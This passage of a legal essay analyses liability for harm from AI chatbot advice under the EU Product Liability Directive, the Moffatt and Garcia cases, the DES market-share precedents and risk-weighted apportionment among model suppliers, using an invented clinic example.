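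The distributor rule comes closest to the idea that the visible seller should answer for what it cannot trace. Article 8(4) extends it to some online marketplaces, broadly those that lead buyers to think the marketplace itself is the supplier. But a distributor can avoid liability by naming a company, even if that company is only the reseller it bought from, which then has a month to name its own supplier. The distributor does not have to say which model the product uses. The delay need not defeat the claim, because under Article 16 the three years for starting proceedings run only once the claimant knows, or should know, which company is liable, though an outer limit, normally ten years, also applies.

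Where several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of them, and Article 14 lets the one that paid pursue the others under national law. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability. The model supplier does have one useful defence under Article 11(1)(f), which exempts a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. A supplier could argue that the firm's system prompt caused the bad advice.

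A directive takes effect through national laws, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but, according to Januschewsky, still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A person injured in a late country generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on the country's old law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

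### Losses and defendants outside the directive

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for certain kinds of damage, but businesses cannot. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. It also covers the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. It does not cover financial losses that occur without any such damage, so a customer who books the wrong flight or makes a bad investment on a chatbot's advice cannot claim.

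According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injury to people even if it is not at fault, but this no-fault liability will not cover lost money. This limit matters for agents that spend money. *Agents IA* also reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from a client's agent with the client.

The clinic may also fall outside the directive, which covers manufacturers, importers and distributors but has no separate category for a professional who uses a product while providing a service. In 2011 the Court of Justice considered a case in which a French hospital's heated mattress had burned a boy during surgery. It held that the old directive does not cover a hospital that only uses equipment made by others, although France could keep its own no-fault rule for hospitals. Article 2(4) of the new directive leaves such national rules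 in place. So a patient can have a no-fault claim against an unfamiliar software firm while having to prove that the clinic was careless. In that case, the law does not make the company that faces the user answer first.

Denmark may end up closer to this view in how it treats shops. Reed Smith reports that the Danish government wants to keep a rule requiring the distributor to show that it did not make the product dangerous, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them. It is uncertain whether the directive permits this, because Article 3 forbids countries from giving consumers either more or less protection than the directive does.

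Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who publishes a small model as a hobby. Januschewsky thinks it probably would not protect a business offering a free tool on its own website. Many open-weight models come from companies that also sell access to them, and some have licences too restrictive to count as open source, so the exemption is probably narrower than it seems. It does not protect a company that builds a volunteer's model into a commercial product, so a victim can still sue that company, which then has nobody from whom to recover the compensation it pays.

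### Whether wrong advice is a defective product

The clinic's patient was harmed by following advice, and the EU's highest court has ruled on that kind of harm. In *Krone* (case C-65/20, decided in 2021), an Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher under the old product liability directive. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a kind of service and the error in it did not make the physical newspaper unsafe.

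A chatbot company will cite this case, and the new directive partly supports its position. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The company can argue that if a sentence about horseradish would not make an e-book defective, the same sentence should not make a chatbot defective.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the newspaper accurately printed advice that a person wrote, whereas a chatbot's software generates the answer. If that answer is dangerous, the software has performed badly at the task it was sold for. Few people would accept that a glucose meter is free of defects just because its error appears as a number on a display. A chatbot that works out a recommendation from a patient's symptoms resembles the meter, while one that only retrieves a leaflet written by a doctor is more like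 the newspaper.

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this distinction for generated text, and the directive's wording does not settle it. Nicolas expects the first judgments to clarify when software errors give rise to a claim. If the courts decide that generated advice is only information, none of the companies covered by Article 8 would be liable under the directive in the clinic case. The patient would then have to rely on national contract and negligence law, and the clinic would be the natural first defendant.

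### What courts have needed to know about the model

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known chatbot case so far, the claimant relied on negligence and nobody identified the model. Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the small claims case, called this position remarkable (Khan, 2024, *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*).

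The tribunal found that the airline owed its users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, gives the damages as $650.88. The airline had told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot as part of its website, regardless of which model it used or who supplied it.

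This supports the seller-first view, but it was an easy case. The right answer was the airline's own policy, which appeared elsewhere on the same website, so anyone could see that the chatbot was wrong. The sum was small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. In an email discussion among lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and the analysis rather superficial. A medical claim would need expert evidence on what the advice should have been and whether it caused the injury. If the clinic then argued that it had been careful, a court might well want to know which models it had allowed to answer and how they had been tested, but the patient would not have to identify which model gave the advice.

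The American version of the brand rule is the "apparent manufacturer" doctrine, which the American Law Institute set out in its influential *Restatement* of tort law. A company that sells another's product as its own is liable as if it had made it, because the buyer relied on the brand name the seller chose to use. The doctrine matters most in the many states that otherwise protect innocent retailers. But under the commentary to the older version of the rule, a seller may avoid being treated as the manufacturer by clearly identifying the real one. Applied to AI, this exception would reward a company for naming its model supplier, but it could also leave the victim with a supplier who is harder to sue. Many states also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product.

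*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested that last point. Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The defendants included the app's maker, its founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the technology. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The European court drew a similar line in *Krone*. The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

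In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. There was no trial, so the ruling shows only that such claims can survive an early challenge in one court. Garcia could also identify the system easily, because she knew which app her son had used and the app's maker had developed its own model. Google's alleged role was public enough for her to describe it in a complaint. If a company bought three models through a router, a claimant would have much less information about the other companies involved.

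### Sellers who cannot pay, cannot be found or are abroad

A claim against a seller is worth little if the seller has no money, and many companies that build products on other people's models are small. The usual answer is insurance, which the Parliament's 2020 proposal would have made compulsory for high-risk systems, with payouts capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Bertolini rejects such caps because no single figure suits both a smart-home gadget and a driverless car. Unlimited liability is harder to insure, however. Article 8(5) of the new directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

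The patient could instead turn to the model supplier, which is likely to be richer. But a claim against a component maker requires proof that its component was defective, which requires knowing which model answered, and the log may be on the servers of a bankrupt company. The seller-first view therefore spares the patient from having to identify the model only while the seller is solvent.

Anonymous sellers are a harder case, and most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied are anonymous. If a software firm buys from such a reseller, the firm's customers can still identify the firm, and it bears the loss itself, which gives it a good reason to buy elsewhere. A consumer who buys directly from the reseller has no such firm to hold responsible. A marketplace or app store may have to answer in the reseller's place if it meets the directive's conditions, but if the reseller is just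 a website that takes payment in cryptocurrency, the consumer has nobody to sue, and a rule about who pays first cannot help.

When a seller's assets and address are outside the EU, the directive tries to provide a substitute defendant inside it. This approach was designed for physical goods. A kettle from outside the EU has an importer, or at least a warehouse that packs and posts it, but a consumer can subscribe to a foreign chatbot without any European company being involved. The AI Act may fill some of the gap, because it requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and of many general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. That representative would probably be liable under Article 8 of the directive. Someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot from a small foreign company may still have to sue abroad or try to enforce a European judgment there.

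### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance exclusions

Sellers can also try to limit or exclude their liability by contract. This fails against an injured person because Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability under the directive. Sellers have more freedom to disclaim liability outside the directive's scope, as with purely financial losses, subject to consumer law. Moffatt's case suggests that such terms need care there too. The airline tried to rely on its contract, but the tribunal noted that the airline had not produced the relevant portions, according to the passage of the decision quoted in the discussion that Daly took part in.

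Contracts between companies, however, decide who bears the cost in the end. Model suppliers' standard terms commonly limit what a business customer can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. Since 2023, several large suppliers have promised to indemnify customers (cover their losses) if somebody sues over copyright, but those promises do not cover a patient's injury. Some terms instead require the customer to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the customer's product. To protect start-ups, Article 12(2) lets a manufacturer agree to waive its right to recover compensation from a small software company whose component it uses.

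A software firm with a few dozen clients cannot renegotiate the terms of a supplier worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The cost therefore tends to fall on the firm, which may know less about the model's weaknesses than the supplier does. Defenders of the seller-first view can reply that the firm knew the terms when it signed and could have set its prices accordingly. This is partly fair, but the arrangement gives the supplier little financial reason to fix the fault. A law could make the right of recourse against large suppliers for personal injury impossible to waive, but the directive does not.

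Bertolini's model depends on sellers being able to insure themselves, but the insurance market has moved towards excluding AI claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that removes cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. A seller that is legally responsible for every answer can now be left without cover for the resulting claims under its ordinary policy.

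Exclusions of this kind often precede a specialised market, as happened with cyber insurance, and there are signs that one is forming for AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors through a start-up called Armilla, with payment depending on whether the system had performed worse than expected. Such a decline is difficult to measure if the model behind a product can change without notice. Insurers also worry that a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once across companies that appear unrelated, and to estimate that risk they need to know which models their customers use. Making the seller pay first therefore spares the victim from having to identify the model, but the seller's insurer is still likely to need that information.

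### The clinic case from injury to recourse

Suppose the clinic is in Germany, the software firm put the chatbot on the market in January 2027, and the patient's losses come to €60,000. Under Bertolini's rule, if the chatbot counted as high-risk, the clinic would pay the patient, who would have no further part in the matter.

Under current law, if the chatbot appeared under the clinic's own brand, the patient can argue that the clinic is a manufacturer. Otherwise the patient has to show under German law that the clinic was careless to let an unsupervised chatbot advise patients. The clinic can easily name the software firm, though, and has good reason to.

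The patient then claims against the firm. The patient does not need to identify which model answered, because the firm is responsible for all three, but must still persuade the court that the dangerous answer was a defect in the software and not mere information, and that following it caused the injury. If the claim succeeds, the firm pays €60,000.

The firm now wants to recover some of the €60,000. Suppose its log shows that supplier B's model gave the advice. B replies that the firm's prompt had instructed the model to avoid sending patients to a doctor, and the court divides the blame equally between them. B's share would be €30,000, but the contract caps its liability to the firm at last year's fees, which were €8,000. The firm bears the other €52,000, which it must pay from its own funds if its insurer excludes generative AI. Without a log, the firm cannot show that any particular supplier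 was liable, and it bears the full €60,000.

With these figures, which are invented but not unusual, the log was worth €8,000 to the firm. If storing and searching years of medical conversations costs more than that, a sensible firm might not keep a log, and the argument that seller liability encourages good records would fail. Without the cap, the log would have been worth €30,000 to the firm. The log would also have been worth more to the patient, who is not bound by the firm's contract and could have used it to claim the full €60,000 from B if the firm had gone bankrupt.

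## The view that doubt about the source should count against the suppliers

If the software firm in the last example has gone bankrupt, the patient can turn only to the three model suppliers, and each can reply that the answer probably came from one of the other two. The patient could lose all three claims even though nobody disputes that one of the models produced the advice.

Long before AI, courts heard cases about guns and pills in which no one could tell which defendant had caused the harm. Some decided that this doubt should count against the defendants, but they set conditions, and AI suppliers would not meet all of them.

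### An operation and a quail hunt

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in a California hospital in 1939 and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder. The muscles around the shoulder wasted away, and he could no longer lift the arm. Several doctors and nurses with different employers had handled him while he was unconscious, and he could not tell which of them had hurt him, or how. The trial judge rejected his claim.

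In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. It required everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the equipment that might have injured him, to explain their conduct. Ybarra had been unconscious and only the staff had access to the evidence, so without such a rule he could recover damages only if they chose to tell him who had been careless. The court limited the ruling to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during treatment, and expected that some defendants might clear themselves. At the new trial, the defendants who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge still found against them.

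The clinic's patient is in a similar position, since other people hold the router log and the billing records. But all of Ybarra's defendants had taken charge of him at some point and owed him care, whereas two of the three model suppliers never received the patient's question.

The hunters in Bertolini's example come from a real case, the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting with Tice and Simonson, who both fired at a quail in his direction although they could see him. A pellet hit his eye, and it could have come from either gun. The judges held both men liable for the entire loss and left "each to absolve himself if he can". Both had been careless, and if each could escape liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing.

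This reasoning depends on every suspect having done something wrong. A supplier has not been careless towards the patient merely because the router might have chosen its model, so the patient would have to show some fault or defect for each of the three suppliers. German law, which would apply to the clinic in the earlier example, has a similar rule and requirement in section 830 of its Civil Code. The patient can more easily show that the supplier whose model caused the harm is among the defendants, because the firm's contracts limit the candidates to three.

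### Liability for DES

DES is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration ordered companies to stop marketing it for this purpose, because it could cause cancer in the patients' daughters ten years or more after exposure. By then, few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock.

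Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumour, sued 11 of these companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because the company that made the pills might not be among those sued. The court also refused to treat the companies as partners in a common plan, since firms in any industry copy each other's methods.

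The judges voted four to three to adopt a new rule, market-share liability. A claimant has to sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company pays a percentage of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. On damages of $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000. One defendant had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

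The majority thought it fairer for negligent companies to bear the cost than for an innocent victim to. They also expected that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own DES had caused. That expectation depends on the formula being identical, because a company with 20% of sales causes about 20% of the injuries only if all the companies' pills are equally dangerous.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. The companies could no more disprove their involvement than Sindell could prove it, and the majority had not said how large a share had to be to count as "substantial". The objection about probability is correct for a single case, and the majority's answer works only over a long series of cases.

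Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when the state's highest court decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). The court used the national market from the start, noting that California had spent years litigating over market shares before settling on national figures. Because national sales might not match the injuries in New York, the majority instead justified making each company pay by the risk it had created for the public as a whole. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore could not escape liability by proving that a particular claimant's mother took another company's pills. The majority saw escaping this way as a windfall for a company that happened to make a more recognisable pill. Judge Mollen, who partly dissented, would have let companies clear themselves and made the remaining ones liable for the full damages.

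The New York Court of Appeals also considered the approach in *Collins v. Lilly*, a 1984 Wisconsin ruling. Under that approach, a court assesses how much risk each company created for the particular claimant, with market share as one factor. The judges called this the most refined approach but rejected it as unworkable across hundreds of cases. They stressed that DES was "a singular case". Courts in Missouri and Iowa had refused to create any remedy for claimants who could not identify the manufacturer.

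The most demanding rule for producers came from the Netherlands, where six daughters sued ten companies and lost in two lower courts. In *DES-arrest; alternatieve aansprakelijkheid van producenten van geneesmiddelen* (1992), the Dutch supreme court held each producer liable for the whole loss under article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code. A daughter could sue just one company. She had to show that the company was at fault in selling DES in the relevant period, that at least one other producer was also at fault in doing so, and that DES had injured her but nobody could still establish which producer's DES it was. She did not have to list every producer. According to *Productie 2 bij verzoekschrift artikel 907*, a document from the later settlement, the companies had argued that the article could not apply because some potentially liable parties were not part of the case.

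An adviser to the Hoge Raad had recommended market-share liability. The court rejected it because victims would bear the loss whenever a producer was bankrupt or untraceable. They would also have to sue as many producers as possible and then litigate over sales figures. A producer that paid a victim could recover from the others, and the court left open whether market share should matter in those claims.

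| Case | Main conditions | Can a defendant clear itself? | What each defendant owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ybarra*, 1944 | Unusual injury under anaesthetic, and defendants who had control | Yes, by explaining its conduct | Full damages if the court still infers carelessness |
| *Summers*, 1948 | Every suspect was careless and is in court | Yes | The whole loss |
| *Sindell*, 1980 | Identical products, and defendants with a substantial market share | Yes | Its market share |
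| *Hymowitz*, 1989 | Identical products sold for use in pregnancy | Only by showing that it was outside this market | Its national market share |
| Hoge Raad, 1992 | At least two producers at fault, and a source nobody can establish | Yes | The whole loss, with recourse |

### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

The new Product Liability Directive deals with missing proof mainly through procedure and contains no market-share rule. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

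Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose such evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such defects, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

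Under Article 10(4), if technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the directive's recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that the case is difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

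In the clinic case, the patient could sue the software firm and ask for the router log. If the firm had a log and withheld it, the court would presume a defect. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if the firm never kept a log, the patient would have to rely on the more demanding test in Article 10(4). A firm might therefore conclude that it is safer not to keep a log.

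The presumptions also concern defects and causation, but the patient of a bankrupt firm needs to know which supplier to sue. The patient might ask the court to presume that supplier C's model was defective and caused the injury, but could make much the same request about A and B. The directive does not specify how a court should handle three such requests about one answer. National rules on joint causation might resolve this, though the Hoge Raad expressly left open whether its DES ruling applies to companies whose liability rests only on product liability law.

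The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped more with identification. It concerned claims based on fault and could have covered businesses and purely financial losses, subject to national law. Because so many companies work on a high-risk AI system, the proposal would have let an injured person, before suing anyone, ask a court to order the system's provider or user to disclose evidence. If a defendant later defied such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output.

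The Commission dropped the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. A patient who wants to see the suppliers' records before deciding whom to sue therefore depends on national procedural rules, which vary widely.

### Weighting each share by risk

Market-share liability worked for DES because the pills were the same, but AI models differ. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares models on a child-safety benchmark's test for emotional grooming and manipulation. Grok 4 scored 0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90%. OpenAI's own models differed almost as much, rising from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2 and then falling to 77% for GPT-5.4. These scores come from one benchmark on one kind of harm, but they make it hard to argue that an answer from one model is as dangerous as an answer from another.

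A court could instead weight each supplier's share of the traffic by how often its model makes harmful errors. If tᵢ is supplier i's share of the traffic and eᵢ is its model's rate of harmful errors, its share of the expected harm is:

sᵢ = (tᵢ × eᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (tⱼ × eⱼ)

The denominator is the sum of traffic times error rate for all the candidates. Suppose the clinic's models A, B and C handle 60%, 30% and 10% of its questions and cause 1, 2 and 10 harmful errors per million answers. C's share is (0.10 × 10) ÷ (0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 10), which is 1.0 ÷ 2.2, or about 45%. The last two columns show the patient's €60,000 divided in the two ways, with the amounts rounded.

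| Model | Share of traffic | Errors per million answers | Expected errors per million questions to the clinic | Share of expected harm | Pays by market share | Pays by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 27% | €36,000 | €16,364 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 27% | €18,000 | €16,364 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 45% | €6,000 | €27,273 |

Dividing liability by market share alone would make A pay the most and C the least, although C is the most likely source of the bad advice. If all three error rates were equal, they would cancel out of the formula and leave only the market shares, so the rule in *Sindell* is a special case of this one.

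If there is no other evidence, the formula also gives the probability that each model wrote the harmful answer. At 45%, C falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that American and English civil courts use. Under ordinary rules, C would therefore win every case like this one and never pay for the harm it caused.

One objection to sharing liability is that careful firms end up paying for careless ones. This happens when liability is divided by market share. If each harmful answer costs €60,000, a million questions to the clinic produce €132,000 of harm. A would pay €79,200 of this, although its model caused only €36,000, and C would pay €13,200, although its model caused €60,000. If C halved its error rate, it would prevent €30,000 of harm but save itself only €3,000, so it would have little reason to improve. With risk-weighted shares, each supplier pays on average for the harm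 its own model causes, and C would save the full €30,000.

This answers the objection only when there are many claims. If the patient is the only person the clinic's chatbot ever injures, at least two suppliers pay for an answer their models did not give. A supplier with thousands of business customers will probably face enough claims for its payments to average out, but a small one may not.

The figures are also hard to obtain. Traffic shares are the easier part, because the suppliers' invoices show how many requests each model handled, and nobody has to reconstruct a national market from decades-old sales. But the router does not distribute questions at random, so if it sends most questions about medicines to C, C's 10% of all traffic understates its share of the relevant questions.

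Measuring error rates is even harder. If doctors checked ten million of A's answers, they would expect to find about ten harmful ones, and chance alone would typically put the estimate off by about 30%. That matters because if C's true rate were 5 errors per million instead of 10, its share would fall from 45% to 29%, and C would go from the most likely source to the least likely. The rate can also depend on who sells the model, as Zhang and colleagues found with Gemini-2.5-flash, so a test of Google's own version could give the wrong figure for a reseller's customers.

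New York's judges rejected Wisconsin's rule because juries would have had to assess the risks afresh in every case. AI cases might take less work, because a public body could measure the risk of each model version once and courts could reuse the result. But developers replace versions quickly, and results from a general medical test may be a poor guide to how a model handles the questions that one clinic's patients ask. Risk-weighted shares are still likely to be more accurate than market shares when error rates differ tenfold, but they could be less accurate when the real differences are small and the measurements are poor.

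### Proposals to divide liability by contribution

Scholars have proposed sharing liability by probability for some time. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a non-binding model code that a group of academics published in 2005, treats each of several possible causes as a cause to the extent that it is likely to have caused the damage. Applying this rule to the clinic gives the same 27%, 27% and 45%.

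In an article published in *PNAS* at the end of October 2026, Hilbert divides responsibility among everyone who shaped an AI system, from those who chose its training objective to the deployer and the user. Each party's share depends on how much its decisions shaped the harmful output, how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. To apply this, Hilbert borrows from the Superfund law of 1980, which governs the clean-up of polluted land in the United States. As Hilbert describes it, each contributor owes its share unless it shows otherwise.

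Superfund is harsher than this description suggests, because a polluter that cannot show a reasonable basis for dividing the cost is generally liable for all of it. In *Burlington Northern* (2009), which Hilbert cites, the US Supreme Court accepted a 9% share for two railway companies. The trial judge had multiplied the railways' share of the site (19%), the share of the time that their part was in use (45%) and the share of the contamination due to the chemicals spilled there (about two-thirds), then increased the result by half to allow for error. The case suggests that courts can accept the kind of rough arithmetic that risk-weighted shares would need.

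The comparison is limited because those polluters had all added something to the site. Hilbert's own example is a similar problem of many hands, with one company supplying data, another training a model, a third adapting it and a fourth deploying it. In the clinic case, two suppliers contributed nothing to the answer, so a court would have to divide the loss twice. If it blamed the software firm's instructions for half of the €60,000, as in the earlier example, it could split the other €30,000 by risk, with A and B each paying €8,182 and C paying €13,636. The second division uses explicit arithmetic, but the 50% in the first is a judgement about blame that no formula supplies.

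Hilbert also proposes presuming a defect whenever an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would help a claimant more than Article 10(4) does, because the claimant would not first have to show that a defect was likely. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over AI and social media algorithms, presents these ideas as repairs to existing law.

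Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, which is mainly concerned with agents whose work is so entangled with a person's that nobody can separate the two contributions. If the origin remains unclear after reasonable efforts to record it, they would replace the inquiry into causation with strict liability for the enterprise or a no-fault scheme for the sector. Without the requirement of reasonable efforts, a company could get the easier treatment by keeping no records.

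Hilbert mentions the US vaccine injury fund as a possible example for such schemes to follow. A tax on each dose finances the fund, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements reached without a government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay the clinic's patient without determining which model produced the answer. But if it charged suppliers a flat fee per answer, A would pay 60% of the cost and C 10%, as under market-share liability. The fund would need error rates to set fair contributions, though it could calculate them once a year instead of in every lawsuit.

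### Suppliers that were never involved

A court might also charge a supplier whose models were never used, which is a more serious objection than overcharging A. Suppose the firm ordered GPT-5 from a reseller that secretly delivered GLM-4-9B, as two of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested appeared to do. A court that assigned shares by the names on the invoices would charge OpenAI for errors in another company's model, though OpenAI had not been paid.

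The simplest protection is to let suppliers clear themselves with their own records, as every DES ruling except New York's did. New York's refusal made some sense for pills sold decades earlier, because a company could prove its innocence only by luck. The same refusal would be a mistake for AI, because a supplier that cannot use its log to escape liability has less reason to keep one. How far such logs can be trusted is a separate, technical matter.

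When one supplier clears itself, the others become more likely to be the source. If A's records show that it received no request from the firm at the time of the injury, the probability rises to 37.5% for B and 62.5% for C. C is now more likely than not to be the source, so the patient might win the full €60,000 from C under ordinary rules, although many judges are reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone.

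Even so, a court may be unable to list all the candidates. This is likely when a reseller bought from other resellers, or when somebody downloaded an open-weight model and ran it privately. The logic of *Sindell* does not justify spreading the loss across the whole industry, since the products differ and most of the companies had no connection with the reseller. It seems fairer to leave the unexplained part of the loss with the company that bought from an untraceable source. If that company is bankrupt, the patient may recover only part of the money, as DES claimants sometimes did in California and New York.

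The Dutch rule would protect the patient better, because any one supplier at fault could have to pay everything. It has an exception for when the harm may have come from a supplier that was not at fault. The suppliers at fault still owe the full amount unless that would be unacceptable in the circumstances, including how likely it is that the blameless supplier was the source. If only C's model were defective, there would be a 55% chance that the answer came from A or B, so C would have a good argument against paying the whole €60,000.

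### Concealment and honest ignorance

The judges in *Sindell* said the drug companies were not to blame for the loss of evidence, which had disappeared mainly because so many years had passed. They distinguished an earlier California case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool. The law required a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the motel had neither. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have been a witness, so the court made the owners prove that their breach had not caused the deaths.

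Justice Rand of the Supreme Court of Canada had made a similar point in *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), another shooting case with two suspects. In his view, if the victim could show that one or both suspects had also made it harder for him to prove who was liable, those who had done so should have to prove their innocence. On this reasoning, destroying the proof is a second wrong, separate from the injury.

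There is also a practical reason to treat concealment more harshly. Suppose C's model gave the advice. C owes €60,000 if a log proves it, but only €27,273 if the log is missing and the court uses risk-weighted shares. The missing log saves C €32,727, which A and B pay instead. A rule that was fair to suppliers who honestly did not know the source would therefore reward one that deliberately hid it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research arguing that some organisations exploit the absence of accountability as a strategic resource. They do not measure how common this is, but a supplier in C's position would have a motive.

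The harsher rule should apply to whoever hid the information, which may not be a model supplier. In the clinic case, the software firm controlled the router log. If it deleted the log after the patient complained, a court should not increase what A, B and C owe, since they had no say in the deletion, but it could bar the firm from recovering anything from them. If Moonshot passed Kimi users' questions to Claude without telling them, as Anthropic alleges, Moonshot should be fully liable for any harm and unable to recover part of the damages from Anthropic. Anthropic might still be liable for a defect in Claude, but not for Moonshot's deception.

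A firm that ordered a named model from a reseller, logged the name and was deceived may still have to compensate its customers as their seller, but it hid nothing and should keep its right to recover from the reseller. A company that kept no log because nobody thought of it falls between this firm and a deliberate concealer. The lifeguard case suggests that courts should treat such a company according to whether it had a duty to keep one. If the law required a log, the company should have to disprove what the log might have shown, whatever its motive. Without that requirement, the missing log is much weaker evidence against the company.

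A victim who cannot find out which model answered can rarely prove that somebody intended to hide it. A rule that applied only to proven deceit would catch a company like Moonshot if a regulator obtained its routing records, but would miss most others. Shifting the burden of proof to suppliers for any breach of a duty to keep records would catch more of them, but would sometimes treat a disorganised small firm like a dishonest one. Courts could soften this by reserving punitive damages, or the loss of recourse, for proven concealment.

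## The view that every output should carry a record of its source

Rules that count doubt against the suppliers deal with a missing log. Another approach makes the log less important by having the AI system attach a record of the source to each output when generating it.

In the clinic case, the patient could then read the model's name from the saved answer without asking the software firm, even if the firm had gone bankrupt. The approach would help even more when the person harmed never used the system. Someone who finds a fake video of themselves on a social network has the file but no seller or contract to consult. The information is also easiest to record when the output is generated, because the system usually has it available then.

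The record is useful only while the output survives with the record attached. A maker's stamp on every DES pill would not have helped Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken the pills decades earlier. AI outputs are more likely to survive, since people tend to keep files and transcripts, but they often keep them as screenshots, which may not preserve the record.

A record's usefulness for accountability depends largely on what it contains. A bare "AI-generated" label doesn't identify the provider or the model, and current rules differ on whether they require more than this.

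### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 sets out four transparency duties, and its fifth paragraph covers how to perform them. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking outputs.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What people must be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | That they are dealing with an AI system |
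| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | That AI generated or manipulated the output, through a machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it |
| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | That the system is operating |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deep fakes or publish certain texts | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
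| 50(5) | All of the above | The same information, clearly and no later than the first interaction or exposure |

No paragraph requires anyone to name the provider, the system or the model. This omission follows from the purpose of the duties, which is to prevent deception. Lawmakers wanted viewers to know that a video was fake and were not writing a rule about liability.

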